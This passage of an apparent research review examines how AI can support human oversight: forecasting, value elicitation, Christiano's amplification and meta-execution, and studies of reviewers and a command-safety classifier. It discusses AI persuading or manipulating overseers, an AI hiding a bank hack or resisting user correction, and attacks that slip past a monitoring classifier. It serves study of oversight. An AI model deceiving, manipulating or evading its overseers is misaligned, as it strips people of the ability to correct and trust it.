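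Ming puts more weight on the nine people who reasoned with the AI and scored better than any of the four models. They also scored higher than the other AI users on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives. But nine is a small sample, and she sorted people into groups afterwards, from records of how they had worked. Some of the nine may also have known the public betting odds, since her notes describe people in this group considering "what the market might be missing". Copying the odds would have given a score of about 3.5.

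AI systems have caught up, or nearly caught up, with skilled forecasters on standard questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professionals scored higher than bots on the forecasting site Metaculus in four successive quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, three times by a statistically clear margin. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* described a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that uses real future events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported that several systems had probably reached the same level (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

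The institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024 and uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer AI systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also says its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

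In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Those people may have had help from AI. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis.

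If forecasters rely on the same models, they may start making the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found no sign that errors typical of AI had spread to the forecasts of Metaculus users. This evidence is inconclusive because forecasters were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and Metaculus users are unusually experienced.

### What forecasting leaves out

Forecasting tournaments specify which outcomes to consider, but an overseer also has to think of them. In Christiano's scheme, for example, the person must remember to ask about the hospital on the bus line. Listing more possible effects does not necessarily improve predictions. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Kanis and colleagues in which using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a business decision, but did not necessarily make their predictions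 more accurate.

An overseer also needs to know what an action would cause, while most forecasting questions ask only what will happen. Asking what will happen *if* someone takes the action seems to solve this, but it can give a misleading answer. Suppose a city is equally likely to have a boom or a slump. In a boom, it has an 80% chance of building a tram and its shops have a 70% chance of doing better. In a slump, these chances are 20% and 30%. Suppose also that the tram has no effect on the shops. The correct forecasts for the shops doing better are then

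if the city builds the tram: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

if it does not: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%

Both forecasts are right, but an overseer who attributes the 24-point difference to the tram is wrong, because all of it comes from the economy.

Events can also test only one of these forecasts. If the city builds the tram, nobody finds out what would have happened without it. An overseer who wrongly rejects a good plan may never discover the mistake, and their record will include only the plans they approved.

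Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, treats conditional questions as an unsolved problem. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. An AI could try to separate causes from coincidences by forecasting every combination of the relevant facts, such as a tram built during a boom and one built during a slump. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but feasible for an AI. At least one company tries something similar, but Astral Codex Ten knows of no studies of how well it works.

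Randomized trials can supply some of the missing answers. They give a policy to some people and withhold it from others, so researchers can compare a forecast of the policy's effect with the measured effect. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) reports that AI forecasts of such effects are informative. The true effect also falls within the AI's forecast ranges about as often as its stated confidence implies, and the AI gives wider ranges for effects that are harder to predict. Of these studies, this one comes closest to what an overseer has to judge, but it doesn't test whether people make better decisions with the AI's forecasts.

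Games allow an even cleaner comparison because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilization, for this reason. Astral Codex Ten expresses hope that the gap in difficulty between ordinary and causal forecasts will be similar in the game and in reality, although reality is harder to forecast.

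Forecasts of an action's distant consequences are hard to score even when the action takes place. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about long-term risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 near-term questions settled by mid-2025. These three years of results are weak evidence about which group's forecasts for the end of the century will be more accurate.

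Experience may also be a poor guide when a field changes quickly. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, perhaps because they start from historical rates of change and adjust only slightly. Some experts disagree that this shows a general fault, because one unexpected trend can make many related forecasts wrong at once.

### Explaining one's own choices

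A helper could improve an overseer's self-knowledge by asking why they approve of an action. But people's sincere explanations of their choices can be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected them.

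Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. Instead, people give reasons that seem plausible to them. These reasons may be correct, but an outside observer might have guessed them too.

In a study by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, participants picked which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Many didn't notice and explained why they preferred the face they had not chosen. Johansson and colleagues found few differences between these explanations and those for real choices.

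Other psychologists think the result depends on what people are asked to report. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can usefully report what they are thinking while they work on a problem, but that their explanations afterwards are less reliable. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, treats the disagreement as typical of the polarized positions on introspection. If Ericsson and Simon are right, a helper should ask an overseer to think aloud while deciding.

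These experiments also concern the causes of choices, which are different from values. A shopper can know that she wants stockings that last without knowing that the stockings' position influenced her choice. But a helper who treats her explanation of the choice as evidence of her values may learn only what she considers a respectable reason.

### When an AI asks the questions

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could learn what people want by interviewing them. The experiment had 388 participants and covered three topics: which articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a program should accept. Each participant had five minutes. GPT-4 asked some participants open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and gave others invented cases to decide. The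 remaining participants described their preferences in a short paragraph or, for the articles, labelled existing examples.

Everyone then answered new questions on the same subject, and GPT-4 used what it had learned to predict their answers. Its score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. If it gave "yes" an 80% chance, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

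Predictions based on interviews were better than those based on written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score also rewarded speed. The advantage over other methods was statistically clear only for articles and emails, so the experiment provides the least evidence on the moral question. Participants found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

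The emails give a simple example of a person misdescribing what they want. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". The participant had probably not thought of universities when writing the rule, and an interviewer could have revealed the omission by making up such an address.

However, these scores measure how well GPT-4 predicted the participants' choices. The participants themselves might have learned nothing, for instance if they already knew that they disliked political articles. They did report that the interviews raised considerations they had not thought of, but Li and colleagues did not test whether they could predict or explain their own choices better afterwards.

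The researchers checked whether the interviews changed people's preferences. For each new question, they compared the share of "yes" answers among people GPT-4 had interviewed with the share among people who had written a paragraph, and found no consistent difference. This comparison would miss changes that cancelled out, for example if the interviews made some people stricter about theft and others more lenient.

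### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, went further and asked people which values were wiser than others. Their 500 participants were representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and told GPT-4 what the chatbot should consider when replying.

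GPT-4 turned each interview into a "values card", a list of what the person pays attention to when making such a choice. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked what good the slogan was meant to protect or asked about a choice the person had made. One idea that came out of these questions was to help the girl find people in her life with more experience. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied, and 97% completed one.

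GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. When most said yes, Klingefjord and colleagues added a link from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links.

The main outcomes were participants' own opinions. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented and 89% thought their value had a fair place in the graph. They also tended to say they finished with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. A comparison group, whose members wrote statements and voted on one another's, gave lower ratings on all the relevant questions.

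People can agree that a card expresses something they care about even if it leaves out what they care about most. A person who thinks abortion is murder may sincerely want the girl to talk to someone older, but mainly want her to continue the pregnancy. In such cases, opponents who both say the card represents them agree less than they seem to.

The stories could also have influenced the votes. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write them so that each change looked like a plausible gain in wisdom, and acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could check this by showing half of the participants a story with the same change in reverse. If most of them also thought that the person had become wiser, the votes would reflect the story rather than the change.

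One result comes closer to an outside check. Klingefjord and colleagues counted women who had considered an abortion as having relevant experience. The value these women expressed most often, helping the girl make her own informed choice, rose in the ranking as more participants' links were added. But it appeared in only 22% of the 60 relevant interviews, so it hardly represents a shared expert view.

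### Checking self-knowledge without an answer key

With no independent record of what a person truly values, experimenters have to test self-knowledge against the person's own choices and statements, and an interviewer can influence both. (Evidence on AI persuasion itself comes later.)

Suppose a man is choosing between a permanent job and freelance work, and an AI asks him only about times when he was short of money. He concludes that security matters most to him. If the AI predicts that he will take the permanent job and he does, that doesn't necessarily show that it understood him, because the interview may have caused the choice. The predictions by Li and colleagues have this weakness in principle, since people answered the test questions after the interview.

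Having the interviewer predict choices the man made before the interview would avoid this, because the interviewer can't have influenced them. But it would also penalize real progress. If the man has taken secure jobs all his life and now realizes that he regrets it, an interviewer who discovers this regret will predict his past choices badly.

A second test is stability, or whether he gives the same answer a month later. He may do so because he remembers what he said, or because he has since signed a mortgage that makes security more important. Even values with an arbitrary origin can look consistent, a finding known as "coherent arbitrariness" (Ariely and colleagues, 2003; covered in Schilbach's 2020 lecture *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*). Ariely and colleagues asked people whether they would buy various goods for a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security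 number, then asked for the most they would pay. People with higher digits offered more, although they still offered more for better goods than for worse ones.

He could also review the whole interview, think it over and say whether he endorses the conclusion. Klingefjord and colleagues relied on a quick version of this test. It lets the person make the final decision, but the people who defended a photograph they hadn't chosen would have passed it too. If the same AI helps him reflect, it can also determine which doubts he considers.

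Reflection is supposed to change some answers, so an interviewer that leaves people's answers unchanged is not necessarily better. Li and colleagues found no shift in preferences, which gives some reassurance that the interviewer did not steer people but no sign that they discovered anything about themselves. When answers do change, none of these tests can show whether people corrected a mistake or were swayed by the interviewer.

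Experimenters can at least measure how much the interviewer affects people's conclusions by randomly assigning them to an AI that stresses security or one that stresses freedom. Suppose 70 of 100 people in the first group conclude that security matters most, compared with 40 of 100 in the second. Then, apart from chance differences between the groups, at least 30% of people would reach a different conclusion depending on which AI they spoke to, even if everyone endorsed their answer and kept to it for years. If the groups agreed, the interviewer's emphasis would be a less likely explanation for their conclusions, but two language models trained on similar text might still push everyone in the same direction.

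## The argument that amplification can protect judgment in unusual situations

An AI that can influence what a person concludes about their own values can presumably also lead them to a bad verdict. Christiano expected that anyone, however careful, could be misled in this way. Trickery, a threat or a bug in the software that displays the question can make a sensible person judge surprisingly badly. An AI trained hard to win that person's approval will probably find inputs that cause such errors, and an AI trained to imitate the person will share their weaknesses. Christiano suggested that many people who each see only a small part of a question could be harder to mislead than any one of them, an approach he called *security amplification*.

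### Errors that copies share

Some errors do not depend on the question. Suppose Hugh, the overseer in Christiano's scheme, has a one in a million chance of giving a disastrous answer to any given question. In the tree of 1,111,111 copies described earlier, the chance that at least one copy gives a disastrous answer is about 67%, and one such answer may be enough to spoil the result.

In 2016, Christiano proposed *reliability amplification* as a remedy. Three copies discuss a question, each proposes an action, and they vote on the proposals. If two sound copies always outvote a faulty one, a disaster requires two failures at once, with a probability of about 3 × (1/1,000,000)², or three in a trillion. The chance of a disaster anywhere in the tree then falls to about one in 300,000.

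Voting may not prevent failures even when most copies are sound. If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random, three copies will usually propose three different answers. Unless the copies can recognize each other's good answers, voting can't bring the failure rate below 1%. The copies also need similar abilities, because a hostile and much cleverer copy could persuade the others to agree with it.

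None of this helps when the question itself causes the error. An argument that persuades one copy of Hugh to sabotage the work will persuade the others too. Voting can make the error more likely. If an input misleads each copy 90% of the time, it misleads a majority of three 97% of the time. Eight votes per solution did not protect the model judge in the mathematics experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, because its bias towards long critiques affected every vote. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same issue for safety techniques, including RLHF. Using several together adds little protection if they all fail in the same circumstances.

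Christiano measured security by how hard it is to find an input on which a person judges badly. If finding such an input takes more work than any opponent can do, people will hardly ever meet one. He wanted each round of amplification to multiply the difficulty of finding one.

### Splitting a question until it is safe

Call an input harmful if it makes a person stop being honest and helpful towards whoever is asking. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest harmful input, and k⁰ the complexity of the "foundational" questions, which are too simple to split. The argument has five steps:

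1. A group can answer any question more complex than k⁰ by splitting it into simpler ones.
2. Every question simpler than kᴬ is safe, by the definition of kᴬ.
3. If kᴬ is greater than k⁰, the group can keep splitting until every piece is simpler than kᴬ.
4. No member then sees anything harmful, so an input that misleads the group must be more complex than one that misleads a single person.
5. A group whose members are themselves such groups is harder still to mislead.

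If kᴬ were below k⁰, some harmful input would be too simple to split. A copy would have to read it whole, and any copy would fail on it.

To define complexity, Christiano imagined picking questions at random by any method that a well-meaning person might use. He might type random letters or ask about an event in his life. Half the time, he would pick a question at random and then take one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that this procedure produces the question Q, then

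k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With base-2 logarithms, a question that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and each additional bit halves its frequency. Even a short, easy question is complex in this sense if it would take many draws to come up.

Subquestions tend to be simpler than the questions they come from, because many questions lead to the same one. "When did the stock market crash?" comes up when someone asks whether the crash caused the Great Depression, and also when someone asks whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If every question has N subquestions, the probability of drawing a particular subquestion Q′ is greater than

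(sum of µ(Q) over all questions Q that lead to Q′) / 2N

The 2 appears because the procedure draws subquestions only half the time, so with 16 subquestions the divisor is 32. The formula guarantees that Q′ is simpler than its parent only if the parent makes up no more than 1/32 of the sum. This means that someone who sees only Q′ should have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing which question it came from. Since 32 is 2⁵, each subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent.

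Suppose 64 questions lead to Q′, each with a complexity of 30 bits. The probability of Q′ is then above 64/32 × 2⁻³⁰ = 2⁻²⁹, so its complexity is below 29 bits and the split has made progress by producing a simpler question. If only eight questions lead to Q′, the formula guarantees only that its complexity is below 32 bits, so Q′ might be more complex than those questions.

In the tram example, hundreds of questions could lead to "How many people over 75 live near this stop?", but only a few could lead to "Does this resident's letter make a good case against the tram?" The second question would also pass anything harmful in the letter to the next person intact. Christiano was sure that researchers would need a better definition of complexity than this one, but he thought any good method of splitting questions would have to lose information in roughly this way.

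### How little is safe to read

Whether kᴬ is greater than k⁰ depends on facts about people, and Christiano suggested a brute-force test of how rare harmful questions are. At one question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week, a person produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He guessed that testers looking for harmful questions would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would. A year's work by ten people could therefore match a test of between 20 million and two billion random questions, so a test equivalent to 100 million (10⁸) is feasible.

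He thought it fairly safe to assume that 10⁸ random questions would include none that could corrupt a careful, well-briefed overseer, but fairly unsafe to assume this of 10³⁰, and he did not know where in between the danger would start. This puts kᴬ between about 27 and 100 bits. These figures are intuitions, and a search could check only the lower one. If we tested 10⁸ random questions and found no harmful ones, we could be 95% confident that harmful questions make up fewer than about three in 100 million. Even at two billion questions a year, checking 10³⁰ would take 5 × 10²⁰ years.

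Dai raised a further problem when he and Christiano discussed a similar kind of search. Testers can remove only the weaknesses they can find and recognize, and an AI with different abilities may find others.

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* works out roughly how much an overseer could read at a time if the number of possible inputs had to stay within these limits:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possibilities | 10³⁰ possibilities |
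|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Picture in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

It calls a person who works under such limits a *low-bandwidth overseer*. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day and can read as much as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer has only 10⁸ possible inputs, so someone could in principle write down his answer to each and replace him with the list. Anyone who doubts that a group could plan a tram line by looking up answers in such a list, no matter how many times, should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could plan one.

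This limits what the evidence from earlier experiments can support. Hugh, with his hour per question, is a high-bandwidth overseer, and so are nearly all the judges in those experiments. They read whole arguments, any of which might have misled them. Such people often judge better with help, but that is no reason to think that a group whose members read about ten words at a time would judge well. The security argument, in turn, does not apply to an overseer who reads a whole debate.

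### Handling a message without reading it

A person normally has to read a question before splitting it, and reading it may be enough to cause harm. Christiano's method for avoiding this is called *meta-execution*. Each person receives a short text containing labels that stand for other messages, and chooses which labels to open. Hugh might see "What should the system do in state [red] after receiving [blue]?", where [blue] is a resident's letter about the tram. He can ask one copy how to divide [blue] into sentences, then pass each sentence, unopened, to another copy. Other copies open the individual words, so no one reads the whole letter.

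The letter writer therefore has little control over what most copies read. These copies mainly read messages from other copies, who are trying not to pass on anything harmful. Christiano hoped that an opponent would have to do extra work to get past this care, and he tried out the idea on three invented weaknesses.

Suppose that Hugh fails whenever he sees, or even thinks of, the words "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, different copies of Hugh open different words and pass on the meaning as "the claim that [x] does not have property [y]", where opening [y] gives "is doing [z]". The group can then understand the sentence without any copy putting the words together. Nobody needs to know that the phrase is dangerous, which matters because the method has to protect against undiscovered weaknesses. An opponent could only get the phrase in front of one copy by creating a situation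 in which another copy is likely to write it, and copies can prevent this by varying their wording at random. If the phrase occasionally turns up by chance, reliability amplification can deal with it. But if Hugh failed at a phrase as common as "one more", he would not be secure enough for the method to start from.

An argument that is wrong but extremely convincing could still mislead Hugh even if he divides up its words, because someone eventually has to evaluate it. He could evaluate it in outline, by asking copies whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b] without opening all three. Then he could look at the list of steps that convinced him and ask whether they should have. If a single step misled him, copies can split that step further. If the outline itself misled him, he can review an outline of how he judged it, then an outline of that review, and so on.

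An argument might still convince him at every level. Christiano calls this a *fixed point*. It would limit security because, after any number of rounds, misleading the group would be no harder than finding that one argument. Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible example, and he was unsure whether an argument that survived every review should count as misleading.

But a fairly ordinary bad habit might produce one. Suppose Hugh treats anything 99.9% certain as certain. He learns that an argument has 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% certain, and that the conclusion needs them all. The chance that every step holds is only 37%, but he accepts the conclusion. When he reviews his reasoning, he applies the same habit and approves of it. Training could correct the habit, but only because statisticians already know about the mistake.

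Some judgments can't be broken into smaller questions. A person may answer a question in twenty seconds without being able to say why, and a thought experiment about torture in a computer simulation may upset him so much that he answers irrationally. Christiano suggested asking the question in many random variations, looking for reasons to distrust intuition on that subject, and treating the reaction as one piece of evidence among others. Comparing the variations will show whether the reaction depends on the wording, but a reaction that is wrong in every variation will go undetected.

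In a note later added to the proposal, Christiano wrote that he still thought the basic approach plausible but had concluded that meta-execution can't work on its own. Even a working version would remove only weaknesses that come from the human overseer, and a model trained on the group's answers could develop new weaknesses during training.

### Skills that cannot be split

Dai pointed out that people have some abilities they can use only on a whole task. A translator has learned from many examples how to turn French sentences into English, but she can't write this knowledge down and can use it only when she reads a whole sentence. If nobody in the group may read a whole sentence, the group can't use her knowledge.

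Christiano expected that the pieces might become so small that the group knew no French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. In effect, he would replace the human with an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common questions. He thought this loss might be acceptable if enough such overseers could together still become arbitrarily clever, which is the universality question again, and if they could learn to use outside experts, such as translators.

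He also had some reason to think that perception can still work when it is split into smaller steps. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* quotes a passage in which he points to debates about pictures, like the cat-or-dog ones described earlier. Debaters can reduce "It's a cat" to the shape of its ears, and then to the angle between two lines. A reader objected that this works only if people can explain how the categories differ. For example, we can reliably tell apart photographs of two people who look alike without being able to describe the difference.

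In 2018, Dai argued that an overseer could lose the ability to be helpful in the same way. To help someone while leaving them in control, people have to work out what a request probably means, what the other person would object to and when to ask. They do this using knowledge of people that they mostly can't put into words. An overseer who saw only small pieces would take requests too literally and fail to notice that they were ambiguous. Dai did not think that outside experts could solve this, because a harmful input might corrupt experts who were consulted about large pieces, and the system wouldn't learn enough by consulting them about small ones.

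Christiano meant something narrower by "corrigibility" than Dai had first thought, as Dai acknowledged. Suppose that Dai asks an AI to make money and it secretly hacks his bank, not realizing that he would object. Christiano regards this as a lack of competence. He would call the AI incorrigible if it had kept the hack secret because it knew that Dai would stop it. Christiano agreed that a small set of simple questions is not enough to detect ambiguities reliably, but he hoped that the system would get better at this as amplification continued.

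This answer is about the AI's intentions, which matter most to Christiano, and is a weaker defence of the overseer's judgment. A well-meaning overseer who misreads requests judges worse than the unaided human it replaced, at least until later rounds restore the understanding lost through splitting. It is uncertain whether they would.

### Mistakes in the splitting itself

Deciding how to split a task is a little like programming, and Dai worried that people would make mistakes when doing it. Christiano himself gave an example in which a group might ask two innocent-sounding questions, first "What does the user want?" and then "What behaviour is best according to those values?" The answer to the first will be slightly wrong, and the best way to serve slightly wrong values may be to stop the user from correcting them.

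Christiano would rather ask, "Given my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?" This leaves room to check with the user and to notice that a step such as "make sure he can't stop me" is bad. The difference is subtle, and Christiano thought people could not avoid such mistakes just by being sensible. They would need a theory of what makes a system resist correction, which did not yet exist. Every copy that split questions this way would also have the same flaw, so voting among copies would not remove it.

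Readers of *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* discussed a compromise in which high-bandwidth overseers would work out the rules for low-bandwidth ones. A high-bandwidth tree of 10¹⁵ people might be large enough to write good rules yet small enough to avoid a harmful input that a tree of 10²⁰ would perhaps encounter. But a corrupted tree might hide the same harmful input in its rules and corrupt whoever checked them.

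### Judgment outside familiar conditions

Christiano's argument assumes that people start out fairly secure, which Dai also doubted. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs chosen or altered to fool them. In 2018, Dai argued that human values probably have the same problems. He had once thought of people as sound judges with a few flaws, like bugs in software, but he had come to suspect that they judge sensibly only in a narrow range of familiar conditions and often badly outside it.

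Even a helpful AI could lead people out of that region. It might give them new powers faster than their moral ideas could develop, or invent entertainments they could not resist. While sincerely trying to help, it might produce moral arguments that are persuasive but wrong. A hostile AI would have an easier job than the AI defending against it, because a manipulator can check whether the target now agrees, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion.

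One reader replied that gut feelings protect people from bad theories. If a theory of society requires killing a class of people, the feeling that this is wrong is a good reason to reject the theory. Dai answered with the example of a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. The player has to decide whether he may switch it off, and whether it matters if he saves the game first or ever means to resume it. Gut feelings developed without any experience of such cases. Leaving the game on isn't a safe choice either, since it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

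Another researcher thought that explicit reasoning would often help people notice their mistakes, since it has worked well in conditions very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that reasoning and intuition can check each other, but noted that they can also err in the same direction. He suggested cults and conspiracy theories as examples of people exploiting such errors in others. A comment on *ironing out the squiggles* cites research on "perceptual wormholes" as evidence that humans are not completely robust to adversarial inputs, though results about perception are only weak evidence about values.

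If Dai is right, Christiano's search for harmful questions could give false reassurance. It draws questions in ways that well-meaning people today would think of, so it would mostly cover familiar conditions. A question that now comes up once in 10³⁰ draws might be common in a society with many simulated minds, so its rarity today would not protect people then. Christiano agreed that people behave badly on some inputs. He said he disagreed mildly with Dai about how important and tractable this problem is compared with others.

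### Kinds of unusual situation and the missing tests

The argument is strongest when someone has chosen the situation to mislead the overseer and the harm depends on one person taking in the whole input, as with a manipulative letter. For dangers that are rare but familiar, the relevant part of the argument is reliability amplification, which helps only if different people miss different cases.

Amplification protects judgment least in unfamiliar kinds of situations. Each small piece of a new situation may look familiar, so everyone could answer their piece correctly without anyone noticing that the whole is new. Splitting up the problem may also remove the unspoken knowledge that would have made an ordinary person hesitate.

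Christiano thought that people could test much of this now by playing the roles themselves. For instance, experimenters could pick a simple idea and see whether a group can make decisions without any member encountering it, even when an opponent writes the inputs. He had tried meta-execution in a programming project and became more optimistic, but he reported no measurements.

Ought's experiment with film reviews, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument, came fairly close to testing this argument for amplification. But the judges read their step in full, and nobody searched systematically for claims that would fool them. The experiment also didn't compare them with people who had read the whole review, so it can't show whether splitting made anyone harder to mislead.

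A later paper on a related idea, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), distinguishes tasks on which good average performance is enough from tasks on which a single failure could be catastrophic. For the second kind, it proposes generating examples that make a model fail and training the model on them. This strengthens a model rather than a human overseer, and it works only on failures that a person or program has found.

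No published experiment appears to have estimated kᴬ or k⁰ for human overseers, or measured how much information people's subquestions leave out. By Christiano's figures, ten people working for about a year could make a start on estimating kᴬ.

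## Reviewers facing rare dangers and skilled persuasion

Security amplification has not been tested, but there is evidence on how reviewers cope with rare dangers and how people respond to an AI that is trying to persuade them.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Claude Code is an AI coding agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks permission for individual commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The rate should be high because most commands are harmless, but users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic suspects that many people approve commands out of habit.

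To test this, the company had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not why. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which reviews commands in place of the user in "auto mode", blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

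Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more requests. The classifier's refusal rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit probably explains much of the decline, although the testers who got through 50 requests may also have approved most quickly from the start.

Anthropic was testing its own product a week before making it the default for most subscribers, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and developers might be more careful with their own files. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder.

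The experiment compared unaided people with an AI alone. It had no group of people who saw the classifier's verdict before deciding, so it can't show how well an amplified overseer would do. The published counts do show how far the two overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

If either the person or the classifier could have stopped a command, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), only six more than the classifier stopped by itself. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful on the commands it missed. If the person had the final say, the result would depend on how often people approved a command despite a warning, which nobody measured.

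It would also depend on false alarms. Anthropic does not report how often the classifier blocks safe commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100% in this test. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, and the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands and 1% of safe ones, then out of 100,000 commands it would block 89 dangerous ones and 999 safe ones, so about 92% of its blocks would be wrong. An agent can often find another way to do a task after a wrong block, but a person who kept seeing wrong warnings would probably learn to ignore them.

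Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions in which users approved commands themselves, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those in auto mode may have been doing different work.

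Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is compatible with the experiment, because someone approving a few important changes is in a different position from someone who has already approved 50 routine commands.

### A trial in which help was measured

Radiologists who read screening mammograms also look for something rare, since screening finds cancer in fewer than 1 in 100 women. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI helps them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or screening with AI support. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious places in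 the image.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found, the false alarms and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) counted the women's *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one, over two years of follow-up.

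| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms per 1,000 women | 14.6 | 14.5 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found, as a share of those found or missed | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and about the same rate of false alarms (women called back for more tests who did not have cancer). They read each examination 1.15 times on average instead of about twice. This is stronger evidence than most experiments on amplified overseers provide, because the assignment was random, the readers were experts doing their normal work, and two radiologists are a demanding standard of comparison.

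The results for missed cancers are less clear. Women in the AI-supported group had 82 interval cancers, compared with 93 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial did meet its goal of showing that AI support was not much worse on this measure.

The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since the groups were randomly assigned and almost equal in size, most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within the two years if screening had missed them. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. This also affects the last row of the table, because the share of cancers found rises when screening detects more slow-growing cancers, even if it misses just as many dangerous ones. Gommers and colleagues did find fewer large and aggressive interval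 cancers with AI support, but they report these counts only descriptively.

The trial tested the risk scores and the marks on the image together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It also did not test the AI alone.

### Why rare but familiar dangers are easier

Next year's tumours will probably resemble thousands in hospital archives whose outcomes doctors already know, so developers can train a helper on those cases and measure how often it is right. They can do the same for commands that delete a database or send private files to a stranger. The testers who approved a dangerous command had probably stopped reading carefully, since the danger was clear from the text. A program doesn't get bored, so it can keep checking commands after people stop paying attention.

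*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in two tasks of this type, breast screening and colonoscopy. In both, the AI points out something the doctor can then look at.

Breast screening is also easier than guarding against an opponent, who can look for cases that the reviewer and the helper both miss. According to Anthropic, the AI safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Even the lower rate matters, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once.

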